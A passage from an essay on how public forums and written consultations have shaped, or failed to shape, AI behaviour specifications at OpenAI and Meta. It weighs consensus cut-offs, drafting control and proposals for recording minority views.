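OpenAI had more control than any participant because its staff selected the requests and its models wrote the answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to act as her boyfriend, and the four answers are to refuse, agree, agree with reminders that it is a program, or ask her age first. A participant who thinks the chatbot should agree but end the conversation after an hour cannot rank that option. He can mention it in his explanation, but it can affect the result only if someone notices it there.

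According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of staff have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves updates. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback, including feedback from deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, but it doesn't say which clauses came from which source. The company calls collective alignment a continuing investment, but does not appear to have published a second round by early December 2026.

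### Looking for a rule that came from a live forum

No published clause of an AI specification, or rule for an AI product, is documented as coming from a live public forum. The nearest case is the muting aid that Meta linked to its forum on virtual reality, which wasn't about AI behaviour.

The companies describe the effects of the AI forums in general terms. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the findings from the chatbot forum "can help plan for future work". Meta's page on the Industry-Wide Forum, updated four months after the event, summarises what participants wanted but names no resulting change. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the organisers say the results will inform research and policy recommendations.

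To show that a forum influenced its rules, a company would have to publish an earlier draft of a rule, the forum result that changed it and the new wording. A match between a finding and a product isn't enough. A majority at the 2023 forum thought that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Many chatbots now do this, but companies had commercial reasons to build memory regardless of the forum's result.

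The forums may have had an effect even without such records, since staff could have read the reports and changed their minds without writing down why. But no direct evidence yet supports the fifth premise for live discussion. An argument that talkative participants shape the rules for AI would first need evidence that participants influence those rules.

Formal commitments don't necessarily go much further. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience" for an earlier written consultation with 1,000 Americans. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* defines this as joining a roundtable and considering and responding to the results. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) use Arnstein's ladder, a scale of public participation, to distinguish such consultation from binding power. They don't regard consultation as illegitimate, but want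 organisers to state which they are offering.

### What is lost without conversation

The three kinds of process give participants and developers control at different points.

| | Public constitution (2023) | OpenAI's study (2025) | Meta's chatbot forum (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Organisers' seeds, plus participants' statements that passed moderation | OpenAI's requests and answers | Organisers' 38 proposals |
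| Contact between participants | Votes on each other's statements | None | Live discussion in small groups |
| Drafting of rules | Researchers | Models and researchers, then internal review | No published rule |
| Participants' approval | Of single statements, not the merged text | None | No text to approve |

Like AI mediation, the two written processes stopped participants from talking over each other, but also from replying to each other. OpenAI's participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input. Huang and colleagues likewise thought discussion between participants might have produced more reflective views.

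Unreflective answers may also be unstable. OpenAI had earlier funded several experiments in public input, and it reported that many of the teams found that opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. The content of a specification might then depend on the day people were asked. Discussion won't necessarily fix this, but it gives people a chance to find objections to their first reaction before a company records it.

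Developers control the questions in written methods, and organisers have similar control over live forums because they write the proposals. *Computing Consensus*, a critical study of Polis, makes the same point about Polis organisers, who set the topic before anyone votes. Participants in a live group can at least tell each other that a question is badly framed, and sometimes persuade the organisers, as Rhodes and her allies partly did in Snohomish County. Someone assessing four answers alone can object only in a comment box.

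Both written processes also looked for agreement. Huang and colleagues kept statements that both opinion groups liked, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across its participants. On divisive subjects, the developer's existing rule, or lack of one, therefore stays in place. A dominant speaker would have the best chance of changing a live group's result on these subjects, so selecting for consensus protects against such speakers partly by leaving the hardest questions to the company.

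### How a small skew could survive or disappear

A modest skew may or may not reach the text, depending on how the developer uses the result. A cut-off can magnify the skew, as the voting threshold could in Snohomish County. In the 2023 experiment, a statement with 86% support in one group and 83% in the other would have scored 0.714 and missed the cut-off. With three more percentage points of support in each group, it would have scored 0.765 and been included in the constitution.

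Drafting can easily outweigh a skew of that size. Even an average pull of three points on a 0–1 scale looked unlikely in the 21 Deliberative Polls, while a reviewer who rejects a proposal removes all of its effect. Reviewers may have good reason to reject a proposal, because they may know about dangers that participants didn't consider. But they are a small group with shared training and commercial interests, and status and confidence probably affect their meetings too.

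Beltoft and colleagues suggest keeping minority views visible by marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision on romantic chatbots might have a main version that allows them with reminders and a minority version that forbids them, along with a record of who supported each and why. The same people would draft both versions, because a badly written minority version is easy to ignore. The record would also show whether the same group kept ending up in the minority.

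The researchers also tested their process in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens proposing rules and a committee of 50 voting on them. With half the seats held by developers, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful rules until more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, it worked however badly the citizens behaved. But the researchers assumed that no developer acted in bad faith, so giving developers more seats was bound to help. The simulated members also voted without influencing each other, so the simulation didn't test the effects of dominance within the committee.

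Asking the public to approve the finished text would be simpler. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Support for the completed guidelines, measured at the end, was 75% to 81% overall and at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers checked. Cost and time therefore don't seem to be good reasons to skip asking the public about the finished text.

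Participants who approve a text might have approved another reading of their answers just as readily. To find out, a developer could give the answers to two drafting teams that don't communicate, at least one of them from outside the company, and let participants choose between the two texts clause by clause. Clauses the teams agreed on would probably depend more on the participants than on the drafters. Where the teams differed, the company could publish both versions with the votes, and explain its choice if it didn't follow the votes.
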